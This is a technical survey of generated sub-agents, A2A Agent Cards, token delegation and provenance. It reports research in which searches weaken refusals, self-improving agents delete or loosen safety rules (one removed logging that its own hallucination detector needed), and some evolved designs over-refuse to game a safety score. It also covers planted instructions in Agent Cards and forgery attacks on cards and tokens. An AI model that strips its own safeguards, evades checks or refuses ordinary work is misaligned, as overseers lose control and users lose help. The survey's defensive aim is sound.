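The examples shown to a meta agent affect how well its designs perform. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, compared three ways of choosing them. On a set of maths problems in several languages, the winning design solved 41.2% of new problems when the meta agent saw every earlier design, as in the original method. The figure was 51.8% when the meta agent saw only the seven hand-made designs and none of the search's own results, and 53.5% when it saw the seven best designs so far.

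AFlow, another early system, also writes workflows as code, but uses a tree search that runs more trials on branches that have scored well. Other systems represent a design as a graph, with agents as nodes and lines of communication as edges.

### Designs found in advance and designs made for each query

Meta Agent Search and AFlow finish searching before anyone uses the result, which is a fixed program that a person can read, test and register like the file-auditor. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from systems such as DyLAN and MAS-Zero, which put together a team for each query. A reviewer can check the generator of those teams in advance, but not the teams themselves. MaAS learns beforehand which building blocks tend to work, then samples a combination for each query, so a reviewer could approve every block without seeing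 the combination that runs.

The generator in *Mimosa Framework* (2026), which creates agent teams for scientific research, uses the same system prompt to write a workflow in a single attempt and to refine it over many rounds.

A design can also keep changing after deployment and still be reviewable. In *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026), an agent revises its workflow only between interactions, so there is always a definite version that someone could inspect. It tests each revision on replayed cases, on records it has not used before or in a limited deployment, and keeps the old version if the new one fails.

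### Performance at equal cost

A team of agents usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so it may score higher only because of the extra calls. Jwalapuram and colleagues therefore compared six automatic design methods with majority voting, in which one model answers a question five times and the most common answer is chosen. They tested science questions, hard maths, software repairs and web research. Voting generally did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was hard maths with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, where generated teams helped significantly.

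They then built a task meant to suit a team, in which agents look up share prices for several investors and work out who reaches a profit target first. GPT-5 with voting solved 57.0%. The best generated design scored 6 points higher at 1.9 times the cost, while a hand-made team reached 96.5% for about the same cost as voting. However, the same people designed that team and the task, and ordinary Python code coordinated the team's agents and picked the winning investor. The result shows how much a specialist who understands a task can gain, but most registered agents won't fit their tasks that closely.

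The generated designs were often simpler than they looked. Half of AFlow's 14 final workflows ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is close to voting. DyLAN scored 53.4% with specialist roles and 54.4% when every agent was a plain "assistant".

*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared two searches that were given the same number of model calls. One tried to improve a single agent's prompt, and the other tried to improve a team of planner, executor and critic. On 134 simulated household tasks, the single agent succeeded on 75.4% and the team on 76.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The team search left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. All the agents ran on the same small model, which may have been too weak to benefit from separate roles.

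*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for five fixed team structures. Single agents matched or beat these teams when both had equal reasoning budgets, unless the single agent's ability to use its context had degraded enough. This exception matters because parent agents often spawn sub-agents to save context.

There is also good evidence for generated designs. *EvoMAS* (2026) evolves multi-agent systems and tests them on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, its designs solved 7.7 percentage points more of the bugs than baselines with the same token budget. Giving a single agent more than ten times its usual tokens raised its score only from 70.4% to 71.4%, so extra tokens alone don't explain the gain.

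Agentic Harness Engineering, another system that Barbaste and colleagues describe, started from an agent with only a shell and evolved a harness that solved 71.9% of the same benchmark. The improvement came from the tools, memory and the software between them, not from changes to the system prompt alone. A parent that can write a child's instructions but not choose its tools, as in Mistral Vibe or Hermes, therefore controls the part that mattered least in that experiment.

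Automatic design can also save people's time. *MetaGen* (2026), which adapts roles and team structure while it runs, came close to its best accuracy with much less hand-written instruction than manual design needed. It also used 85% to 91% fewer tokens than four earlier multi-agent systems, though this comparison did not include a single-agent baseline.

A search has a fixed cost as well, which the design must earn back through use. Suppose the search costs D, the old agent costs c per question and answers a share a of them correctly, and the new one has cost c′ and accuracy a′. After n questions, the new agent is cheaper per correct answer if:

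(D + n·c′) / (n·a′) < c / a

which means n > D / (a′·c/a − c′), provided that the bottom of the fraction is positive. As an invented example, take an old agent that costs 1 cent per question and gets 60% right, and a new one that costs 1.1 cents and gets 72% right. The new agent saves 0.1 cents per question at equal output, so a $15 search pays off after 15,000 questions. El and colleagues found about this break-even point on two of their four datasets. On the other two, including the maths problems where accuracy rose most, the new agents cost so much to run that the search never paid off.

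A parent that writes one definition for one task avoids running a search, but it also gives up the testing that made the searched designs better. Most of these studies used models that newer ones have since replaced. In Jwalapuram and colleagues' tests, generated teams helped more with stronger models, so current models may well benefit more from them.

### A workflow search that reduced refusals

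In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether a search for better performance can make a system less safe. They ran AFlow for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of small programming tasks, with the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The search started from a workflow with a single step that generated an answer, and it scored workflows only on their success at programming. They then gave the first and final workflows requests for harmful code from a separate benchmark, RedCode-Gen.

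| | First workflow | Final workflow | Final workflow with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The final workflow came from a search that nobody had attacked, used an unchanged model, and looked harmless. It generated three answers independently and then selected one. In one case, the selection step rejected an answer that only simulated contact with an attacker's server in favor of one that actually connected to it, because the second was more detailed. Choosing the most complete answer is sensible for programming tasks, but it also means that one compliant answer can override two refusals.

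A rough calculation suggests that this effect could be large. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of requests, all three would refuse the same request 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the observed 5.6%. But the attempts were probably not independent, because the researchers ran the model with little randomness and the same model tends to refuse the same requests. The new prompts that the search wrote may therefore account for part of the drop.

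The experiment tested one model, one search and one final workflow, and it did not include a hand-written workflow with the same "best of three" structure. But half of AFlow's workflows in Jwalapuram and colleagues' study had this structure. A hand-written version might reduce refusals just as much.

### Searching with safety in the score

Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, scored agent designs both on a capability benchmark and on how safely they answered harmful questions reworded to get past a model's defences. The search began with seven hand-made designs running on GPT-4o mini. In each of 20 generations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new designs by altering or combining earlier ones, and the program kept designs that no similar design beat on both scores.

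The paper's headline is a 79.4% average improvement in safety. This is a relative figure, measured from the safest hand-made design, which scored 40.8%:

| Capability benchmark | Best hand-made capability score | Capability score of the chosen evolved design | Its safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 78.0 | 62.0 | 86.0% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 81.6 | 84.0 | 84.4% |
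| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 49.2% |

Two of the three runs greatly improved safety. One of those two scored 16 points lower on reading comprehension than the best hand-made design, which is inconsistent with the paper's summary that capability stayed the same or improved.

The search also produced designs that exploit the safety test, because they tend to refuse anything outside their usual questions. One scored 95.2% for safety but only 49.6% on a test of helpfulness, where the hand-made designs scored about 87%. A safety test should therefore be paired with a second test to catch agents that are safe only because they do nothing.

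Another mode rewarded both capability and unsafe answers. Its most harmful design answered 81.6% of the questions unsafely, compared with 76.8% for the worst hand-made design, though the margins of error overlap. The design with the best reading score answered 26.0% unsafely, a lower rate than any hand-made design.

A third mode rewarded capability alone, as AFlow's search had. Its three winning designs scored 39.4%, 43.8% and 58.0% for safety, compared with 17.8% to 55.6% for the three hand-made designs. These scores are the best evidence against a general rule that searching for performance weakens refusals. The effect probably depends on which structure wins, and Shao and colleagues' search happened to find one that favoured compliance.

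Hand-made designs aren't necessarily safe. Their safety scores in the first experiment ranged from 18.0% to 40.8%, even though they all used the same model. The scores are also not very stable. The design that scored 18.0% gave safe answers to about 54% of the questions in the second experiment, a difference much larger than the stated margins of error can explain.

### Safeguards that disappear during improvement

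*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) examines how agents can lose safeguards during an automated search. The agents start with four written rules against one kind of harm, such as logging in with another user's password. Because the rules overlap, deleting one often has no effect that a test can detect. So and colleagues therefore measure the loss by margin, the smallest number of rules that must be removed before harm exceeds 5%. Agents with margins of 2 and 1 can look equally safe.

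The researchers ran 411 improvement loops with different rules for accepting a change. In one loop, the test for harm covered every risky task in its batch and still let through three deletions in a row. The final agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with its original model and in 57.5% with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. A parent agent makes the same kind of switch when it gives a tested definition to a cheaper model.

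Stricter testing helps against accidental deletions but not against profitable ones. Checking permissions takes time, and in a simulated operations service that allowed only three steps per task, one model completed 30% of harmless tasks with all four rules and 100% with none. Deleting a rule there is a real improvement by the score. Larger tests make this worse, because the evidence for a gain g over n tasks grows as:

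z = g·√n / σ

where σ is the spread of the differences between tasks. At one level of cost, all six loops that tested changes on 20 tasks kept their protection, and all six that used 40 tasks lost it.

In 393 of the 411 loops, the program deliberately proposed deleting a rule, so these loops show what an acceptance test would let through, not how often a model would try to delete one. In the other 18, a model rewrote the agent freely. It seldom deleted rules outright, but it loosened the checks inside them. When tested alone, the rewritten rules let harm through at a rate 19 percentage points higher than the originals did. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-improving coding agent also cited by So and colleagues, removed the logging its own hallucination detector needed.

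Two remedies preserved the margin in these tests: making the safety text read-only, and testing each new version with one rule removed at a time. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes further and recommends keeping safeguards outside the part the agent can edit and reviewing the evolved code before use. The file-auditor's tool list is a safeguard of this kind if the harness enforces it and the parent cannot change it.

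A design can also become unsafe when its environment changes. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks its permission before every action. To save money, a model edits the agent to reuse the answer until its access token changes. The edited agent passes every test until the service introduces a kind of permission that someone else can revoke without changing the token. It then keeps acting after its permission is revoked, while the original agent still works correctly.

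When the researchers introduced such changes, 22 of 24 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. In a second experiment with 48 searches, programs that relied on old scores kept unsafe agents running in 22 searches, although the archive for each of those searches contained a correct alternative. Rerunning the tests under the new rules fixed all 22 cases, but independent tests still found three unsafe agents among the 48. A registered agent has the same weakness, because it was also approved under a particular set of rules.

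### A parent that writes one prompt

The explanation for these results depends on a process that generates many candidates, scores them and selects among them repeatedly. A parent that writes a single file-auditor and starts it does none of this, so nothing favours a prompt that gets around refusals. The drop from 36.3% to 5.6% therefore does not estimate what happens when an ordinary parent spawns a child. None of the studies measures that directly. One way to do so would be to give the same harmful requests to a child with a one-off prompt and a child with a reviewed definition.

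Some of these causes can arise without a search. Claude Code's workflows make it easy for a parent agent to write a script that starts three agents and keeps the most complete answer. If one agent refuses and another complies, the script may discard the refusal, as the AFlow workflow did. For refusals to count, the script's author has to write that into the selection step. Shao and colleagues' safety instruction had only a small effect, which suggests that a fixed rule in code would be more reliable than an instruction.

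A parent may also leave out something that the child needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and inside three fixed structures, scoring more than 60,000 answers. Two of the structures changed average safety scores by less than 2 percentage points. The third, which split each question among several workers and combined their replies, lowered the average by 7.3 points. Its splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered a different question from the one in the test.

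Gringras attributes much of the effect to this change of format, so the effect doesn't show that the models became less safe. On one test of whether models flatter the user, the same structure lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. But information can go missing in the same way in any delegation. If a user says never to print passwords and the parent asks the file-auditor only to "report outdated settings", the auditor may quote a password without disobeying any instruction it received.

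Shao and colleagues' test of agent-written tools is the closest experiment to ordinary run-time generation, since it involved no search and no score. They gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool, for example to unpack an archive file. In the second, it could reuse the tool in a riskier setting, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In about half of these cases the tool had a flaw, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

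These rates have no baseline, such as agents that solved the second task without a saved tool or with one a person wrote. The models often wrote and reused unsafe tools, but it is unclear whether generating tools made the agents less safe. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. The same failure still seems likely in generated agents, because a definition that was adequate for a folder of harmless files may be reused on a folder containing keys.

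Reuse can also bring back selection, because a parent that saves the definitions that worked and calls them again, as OpenSage allows, is running a slow version of the search loop with task success as its score. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studies agents that save their own skills this way. Usefulness rose in 15 of 21 settings, and harm on malicious tasks rose in 17, partly because an agent can save an unsafe step along with a useful procedure after a successful run. Harm in later sessions was less common than unsafe saved skills, since a saved skill can do damage only if an agent finds it and uses it again. Reviewing definitions when they are saved would therefore catch many of these problems before they spread, with far less work than reviewing every child a parent starts.

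## Company registries, signed Agent Cards and agent identities

Reviewing agent definitions before reuse requires a place to keep the approved versions and a way to withdraw them. Many companies want a registry for this, a managed list of known agents with their owners, versions and permissions. For example, a platform team that wants to offer its reviewed file-auditor to the company's other teams has to name someone responsible for the auditor, give the auditor an identity, let other agents find it, and be able to shut it off.

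### Registering the file-auditor

Microsoft has released Entra Agent ID, which extends its login and access service to AI agents. The platform team first creates a blueprint, a template from which it can make many agent identities. Microsoft has the creator name an owner, who administers the blueprint, and a sponsor, who is accountable for it. If other agents will call the auditor, the creator also defines a scope, a named permission for those requests.

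Each team can then have its own copy of the auditor, with its own identity. The blueprint holds the credentials, and each copy uses them to get an access token, a piece of signed data that it presents to a service with its requests. Microsoft also gives each copy the permissions granted to the blueprint, so an administrator can approve the auditor once instead of once per team. But if one team needs an extra permission and someone grants it to the blueprint, every copy gets it. Anyone who stole the blueprint's credentials could probably act as any of the copies.

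Tracing one copy takes some work because an agent identity looks like any other application in the activity logs for Graph, Microsoft's main programming interface. Microsoft advises administrators to combine these logs with the sign-in records. The blueprint also does not fix the auditor's instructions, so the team still has to keep the reviewed definition under version control and make sure that the running copies use it.

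Google Cloud puts more emphasis on checking traffic. Its product executive Michael Gerstenhaber, in Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud unpacks governance challenges of AI agents*, describes registries of agents, skills and tool servers, and a gateway that applies company-wide policies. If an agent builds a flawed workflow, the gateway should still block unauthorised access. This could protect a company from unregistered generated agents if their traffic passes through the gateway.

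Gerstenhaber also suggests that companies may never need to retire an agent, because people or automated judges can correct it by adding to its memory. This is a problem for a registry of reviewed versions, because after months of such corrections the file-auditor may behave quite differently from the agent the reviewer approved, even though its entry and version number are the same.

### The fields of an Agent Card

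For agents to find and call each other across companies and frameworks, Google created the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, which the Linux Foundation now governs. Each agent that accepts tasks through A2A publishes an Agent Card, a JSON file describing the agent and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents the fields in version 1 of the protocol:

| Field | Required | Value for the file-auditor |
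|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | "file-auditor" and a sentence on what it does |
| `version` | Yes | 1.2.0 |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Its address, message format and A2A version |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Optional protocol features, such as sending results as they arrive |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Plain text |
| `skills` | Yes | One skill, with an identifier, name, description and tags |
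| `provider` | No | The company's name and website |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | How callers log in and which scopes they need |
| `signatures` | No | One or more digital signatures |

According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client can fetch an agent's card from a standard path on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, search for it in a curated catalogue, or be configured with its address. The protocol does not define a standard registry, and Ghumare (2026) notes in *A2A v1.0* that skills are only names, tags and examples. A parent agent that needs an auditor must therefore use a model or its own routing table to decide whether "configuration review" means the same thing as auditing.

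Public Agent Cards are still rare. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports a July 2026 check of 20,185 responding hosts from an API catalogue, which found 65 providers with a card. The count can't include cards on companies' internal networks, where an auditor like this one would normally be.

### Making and checking a signature

A client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the server. If an attacker changes only the address in the file-auditor's card, the client will send its configuration files to the attacker. *Card Signing*, a manual page for the AG2 agent framework, adds that a forged card could remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent does not have.

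To prevent such changes, the platform team can sign the card with a private key, and clients can check the signature with the matching public key. Both sides must first agree on the exact bytes, because two programs can write the same JSON with different spacing or field order. The specification therefore requires a canonical form, with fields in alphabetical order, no unnecessary spaces and certain default values removed. This fragment of the file-auditor's card

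```
{ "version": "1.2.0",
  "name": "file-auditor",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": false, "extensions": [] } }
```

becomes

```
{"capabilities":{"streaming":false},"name":"file-auditor","version":"1.2.0"}
```

The empty list of extensions disappears because an empty optional list is a default value. The `streaming` entry remains because someone set it explicitly. The signer also leaves out the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself, and then computes:

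```
signing input = BASE64URL(header) + "." + BASE64URL(canonical card)
signature     = Sign(private key, signing input)
```

BASE64URL encodes bytes as plain characters. The header identifies the signing algorithm and the key, and may include the address of a file containing the public key. To check the card, a client removes the signatures, rebuilds the canonical form and verifies the result with the public key. The check fails if even one character of the auditor's address has changed.

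An attacker can misuse the optional key address by signing a false card with a new key and putting that key's address in the header. A client that fetches the key from that address will find the signature valid. The client therefore has to know independently that the key belongs to the platform team, for example from a list of trusted keys. Ghumare makes the broader point that a client should verify the signature first and then decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

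Signing Agent Cards is optional in A2A, and AG2 does not require clients to check signatures, so an AG2 server may sign its card without any of its clients checking the signature.

### What a signed card leaves out

An Agent Card has no field for the system prompt, the language model or the internal tools. The platform team could rewrite the auditor's instructions, switch it to a cheaper model and give it shell access without changing the card, and the old signature would still be valid. The version number would show the change only if the team remembered to raise it.

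A signature also can't show whether a skill's description is true or what the agent will do with a particular file. Ghumare describes cards whose descriptions or sample prompts contain malicious instructions aimed at the model that reads them. A valid signature on such a card identifies the key that signed it but doesn't stop the client's model from reading those instructions.

Old cards are another weakness, because the specification forbids the use of expired or revoked keys but does not require an expiry date for the card itself. An attacker who can answer requests for the auditor's card could therefore send last year's version, which may list an address the company has since given up. The client would accept it as long as the key remained valid.

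### Calling the auditor and shutting it off

Before calling the auditor, a client reads the login method in its Agent Card and gets credentials separately. The auditor's server must authenticate every request, but the company decides what each caller may do.

If the auditor finds during a job that it needs another permission, perhaps to open a restricted folder, it pauses the task in a state called `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and explains what it needs. If the caller is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches a person. Ghumare stresses that entering this state grants nothing, and that agents must not assume a credential obtained for one interruption covers later messages. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the auditor, because every agent in between could read a credential passed back down the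 chain.

Withdrawing the auditor takes several separate steps:

- Removing it from the company's catalogue stops new clients from finding it there, but existing clients still have its address.
- Taking down its card works only after a delay, since clients may use a cached copy until it expires.
- Revoking the signing key invalidates every card signed with that key, including the cards of other agents.
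- Disabling its credentials prevents it from getting new tokens, but tokens it already has may work until they expire.

None of these necessarily stops a job already in progress. To stop a running job, the team has to stop the auditor's process and any child processes it has started.

### Children made from deployed code

Publishing a card makes sense for an agent that keeps the same address for months, but not for a child that lasts four seconds. Cloudflare, which runs customers' programs on its network, instead registers the kind of child in advance. Under the rules in its *Sub-agents*, a parent can start a child only if the deployed program already includes the child's class, the code that defines it. Once the team has deployed a `FileAuditor` class, for example, a parent can create any number of named auditors from it, each with its own database.

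The framework records each child's class, name and creation time in a registry that belongs to the parent, and a child can look up its full line of ancestors. Aborting a child also aborts its descendants, but the next call to the child restarts it with its data intact. Deleting a child also wipes its data. The parent does not automatically see or manage workflows that a child has started.

This is much stricter than Claude Managed Agents, where the parent can write an inline agent that no developer has seen. But a developer could still write a class that takes its system prompt as an argument. The company would then have reviewed and deployed the code as usual, but a model would write the instructions at run time.

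### Three kinds of credential for a short-lived child

OAuth is the standard by which most online services let an application act for a user. It normally expects the application to register beforehand. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft proposal from July, objects that agents start on demand and cannot register at that moment. A builder has three main options:

| What the child uses | Whom the service can identify | Can someone revoke the child's access alone? |
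|---|---|---|
| Its parent's credential | Only the parent | No |
| An identity of its own | The child, but not necessarily its parent | Yes |
| A token that records the delegation chain | The child and the agents above it | Yes, if the token can be revoked separately |

Sharing the parent's credential, as Hermes does, is the simplest choice, but if one of 40 file-auditors misbehaves, the administrator has to cut off all 40 and their parent. Giving each sub-agent its own identity solves that problem, but the system must create the identity within moments of the sub-agent starting and remove it afterwards. A token with a delegation chain can be set to expire after a few minutes and needs no permanent registry entry, but every service that receives it has to support the format.

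OAuth already has a basic form of delegation chain. RFC 8693, a standard from 2020 for exchanging one token for another, defines a field called `act`, short for actor. Suppose Alice's main agent starts a file-auditor, which starts a settings-checker to examine the web server's files:

```
{ "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "settings-checker",
           "act": { "sub": "file-auditor",
                    "act": { "sub": "main-agent" } } } }
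```

The outermost actor is the agent making the request, and the earlier ones are nested inside. Asor (2026) explains in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* that a service considers only the current actor when it decides whether to allow an action, and the earlier actors are there as a history for auditors. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026) raises two further problems: the field records who the agents were but not what limits applied at each step, and the server that issues the token writes the history without cryptographic confirmation from the agents that delegated.

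### The state of the IETF drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has several proposals for these problems but no finished standard that enforces narrower permissions at every step. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless someone replaces it. A draft carries more weight once an IETF working group adopts it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the main general proposal. WIMSE, the group that works on identities for running software, has adopted it and continues it as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a work item of the OAuth group, reached version 08 in March. It describes tokens that carry the user's identity and the context of a request from service to service within one trusted domain.

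*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts that format by putting the agent in `act` and the person or system it works for in `sub`. If the agent is working independently, it goes in `sub`. The May version of this individual draft was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* and *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* are also individual proposals. The first would add a `delegation_chain` field beside `act`, listing the full history in order. Asor's draft, from late August, goes further and specifies how a service can check each reduction in authority. Asor works at Attenu and supplies a software library for the draft, so the company has an interest in its adoption.

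### One permission through two hops

In Asor's scheme, each agent receives a signed token with its own limits, and each child's token refers to its parent's. Suppose Alice's company issues a token to the main agent at 10:00. The chain could look like this:

| | Main agent | File-auditor | Settings-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | read, write | read | read |
| Folders | `config/`, `backup/` | `config/` | `config/web/` |
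| Most files it may read | 500 | 40 | 5 |
| Position in the chain | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum chain length | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Expires at | 10:30 | 10:10 | 10:06 |
| Fingerprint of the parent's token | None | Main agent's token | File-auditor's token |

At 10:04, the settings-checker asks a file server to open a file in `config/web/` and presents all three tokens. The server checks every signature and verifies that the first token comes from an issuer it trusts. It recomputes the fingerprints, which are SHA-256 hashes of the parent tokens' exact contents. Then it checks that the chain is short enough, that no token has expired and that each set of permissions lies within the one before:

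{read} ⊆ {read} ⊆ {read, write} and 5 ≤ 40 ≤ 500

The settings-checker must also prove that it holds the private key tied to its token, so a copied token is useless on its own. Finally, the server checks whether the token has been revoked, using a status list that it may have saved earlier, and whether the requested action is within the settings-checker's limits.

If the file-auditor follows a planted instruction and creates a child token with write access, the server refuses the token because the auditor's own token allows only reading. The server also refuses a child token that leaves out the limit on files, since a missing limit would mean unlimited access. The fingerprint prevents splicing, in which an attacker presents a child's token together with a broader token that is not its real parent.

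Asor requires a trusted key for the first token but doesn't seem to specify which key must sign the later ones. A sensible rule would require the file-auditor's token to be signed by the main agent's key or a trusted issuer. Without such a rule, anyone who captured the main agent's token could compute its fingerprint, write a child token tied to their own key and sign it. A server that accepted any valid signature on child tokens would then let the attacker in, despite the proof of possession.

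Asor acknowledges that the scheme has limits. The main agent's broader token stays valid after the agent creates a narrower one. A server using an old copy of the status list may accept a revoked token, so Asor recommends lifetimes of seconds to minutes. The format does not limit how many children one parent can have.

### Checking a new agent against an envelope

Instead of comparing each child with its parent, a system can compare it with a document that covers the whole application. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, call this document's limits a behavioural envelope. It sets which tools each agent may use, who may start which children, how many, how deep the tree may go and which actions need a person's approval. In the format of their prototype, a rule for the file-auditor could look like this:

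```
graph_reshape:
  allowed: true
  permitted_changes:
    - kind: spawn_instance
      of_agent: file-auditor
      max_concurrent: 3
      for_callers: [coordinator]
```

Under this rule, only the coordinator can start auditors, and it can have up to three running at once. Luo and Leon-Garcia propose giving every spawned agent its own identity, separate from its parent's, its user's and its model's. An orchestrator, which may itself be a language model, requests permissions for the new agent, and a checker made of ordinary code compares the request with the permission envelope. The orchestrator cannot change the envelope, because that requires a new specification with separate authorisation.

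After the child starts, its calls to tools and other agents pass through a layer called the agent mesh. The mesh can allow a call, block it, remove part of its content or send it to a person. Like the gate that Cai and colleagues propose, the mesh works only if every call passes through it.

The envelope doesn't require attenuation. In the prototype's sample specification, the coordinator can read files but not fetch web pages, yet it may start researchers that can do both. This makes specialists possible, as with Gemini CLI's `pr-creator`. But a planted instruction could lead the coordinator to pass confidential text to a researcher, which could then send it out in a web request. Rules that look safe for each agent separately may therefore be unsafe in combination. Luo and Leon-Garcia recognise that some risks appear only in a sequence of actions, and want the system to check sequences as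 well.

The prototype ran on three scenarios with Claude Haiku 4.5. In 75 of the 150 runs, every agent could, by design, see all the tools but had no permission to use them. The agents proposed 187 forbidden actions in these runs, and the mesh blocked all of them. In the other 75 runs, it blocked all 16 forbidden actions that the agents proposed.

These results show that the permission checks worked in the cases that came up, but Luo and Leon-Garcia do not present them as a security evaluation. A script approved every request meant for a person. The runs also tested spawning very little. On average, the set of agents changed once per run in one scenario and once every two runs in another, and it never changed in the third. In the emergency-response scenario, the new agent was a hazardous-materials coordinator that the specification already allowed for. Their proposal leaves open how to set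 limits for a kind of agent that nobody foresaw.

### Registering templates instead of instances

A common and realistic objection to registries is that they either miss short-lived agents or fill up with entries that nobody owns. A file-auditor that runs for four seconds may finish before anyone can approve its entry. If the registry added entries automatically, a team that ran one workflow of 1,000 agents every working day would add about 250,000 entries a year. Each could list the team's manager as its owner, but the manager would not recognise any of them.

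Unused entries are already a concern for longer-lived agents. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation, lists a default inactivity policy and a preview of lifecycle policies for agent identities. These policies can remove old entries, but they don't give anyone a reason to look at an agent while it is running.

The best reply to the objection is to register the template that agents are created from. Microsoft's blueprints, Cloudflare's classes and the agent types in an envelope all allow this in different ways. One reviewed entry, with an owner who knows what the agents are for, can cover 250,000 file-auditors. If the auditors turn out to be dangerous, the owner can withdraw the template and prevent new ones from starting. Each running auditor still needs its own identifier in tokens and logs, so that an investigator can find the one that opened a particular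 file, but it does not need a permanent registry entry.

This works well for templates that fix something worth reviewing, such as a reader role without a shell. A "general helper" template with a shell and a blank instructions field would also satisfy a rule that every agent must come from a registered template, but approving it would mean approving almost anything. In both cases, every child of a template has the same registry entry, so the entry can't show which instructions a particular child received.

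## Signing a definition that a model has just written

An organisation needs a separate record for each child agent to find out which instructions that child received. Software companies face a similar problem, because users who receive a finished file want to know which source code and build system produced it. Some of the methods for tracing a program's origin also work for generated agents.

### Hashes, signatures and build records

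A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. A digital signature, such as one on an Agent Card, shows that the holder of a particular private key signed the hash.

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file came to exist. The in-toto framework gives these statements a common format, with the file's hash, a type and a set of claims. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for what a build record should contain and how to check it. A verifier checks the signature, compares the file's hash with the one in the record, and compares the builder and its settings with the expected values.

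SLSA defines source as anything that people wrote or reviewed directly, and it traces provenance no further back. A definition that a model wrote and nobody read doesn't qualify as source. It is closer to build output, with the parent agent as the build process and the parent's conversation as the input.

### A record for one file-auditor

Suppose Alice's main agent writes a file-auditor during a task. The harness could attach this record to it, in which the hashes are invented and shortened:

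| Field | Value | How the harness knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the definition | `4b1f…` | It hashes the text it is about to run |
| Parent | Main agent, session 81 | It runs that session |
| Model that wrote the text | Name and exact version | The model provider reports them |
| Hashes of the inputs | Task message `9d02…`, `config/web.yaml` `c7a5…` | It passed both to the model |
| Policy | Sub-agent policy, version 14 | It applied the policy |
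| Checks | Tool list within the reader role: passed | It ran the check |
| Person responsible | Alice | She logged in |
| Time | 10:04:07 | It reads the clock |
| Signing key | Harness key 3 | It holds the key |

Hashing each input separately is useful after something goes wrong. If Alice's team finds a planted line in `web.yaml` the next day, they can search for every definition with `c7a5…` among its inputs and recheck those agents' work. A single hash of the whole conversation would not allow this search, because every conversation is different. The team also has to keep the inputs themselves, since nobody can recover a text from its hash.

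*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes an in-toto format for coding agents that includes most of these fields. Its records describe the sessions behind a finished code change, rather than an agent's definition. The format has separate entries for the model that the harness requested and the model that actually ran. But these entries and the one for the parent session are optional, so a valid record could leave out where a sub-agent came from. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing packages. They do not report running the system.

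### Changing one word

The file-auditor's instructions end with "Do not propose commands to run." On another run, the same parent might write "suggest" instead of "propose", or leave out "not". Suppose a company has approved only the first wording:

| Generated definition | Hash | List of approved hashes | Rule: only `Read`, `Grep` and `Glob` |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not propose commands to run." | `4b1f…` | Accept | Accept |
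| "Do not suggest commands to run." | `d83a…` | Refuse | Accept |
| "Do propose commands to run." | `07ce…` | Refuse | Accept |
| The first wording, with a shell added to the tools | `e619…` | Refuse | Refuse |

The four hashes have no visible relation to one another, so a verifier that has only the hashes can't distinguish a harmless synonym from a reversal of meaning. This strictness suits registered agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) simulates a system that compares the hash of an agent's system prompt with the approved hash just before the model runs, and refuses any mismatch. A list of approved hashes would refuse nearly every generated definition. If the harness added each new hash automatically, the list would accept every definition and serve only as a log.

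Some software builds have the same difficulty. SLSA warns that a record listing the commands of a build is impractical to verify if the commands change every time. It recommends keeping the commands in a source repository and checking which repository the build used. For a generated agent, the equivalent is a rule about the generator and its limits:

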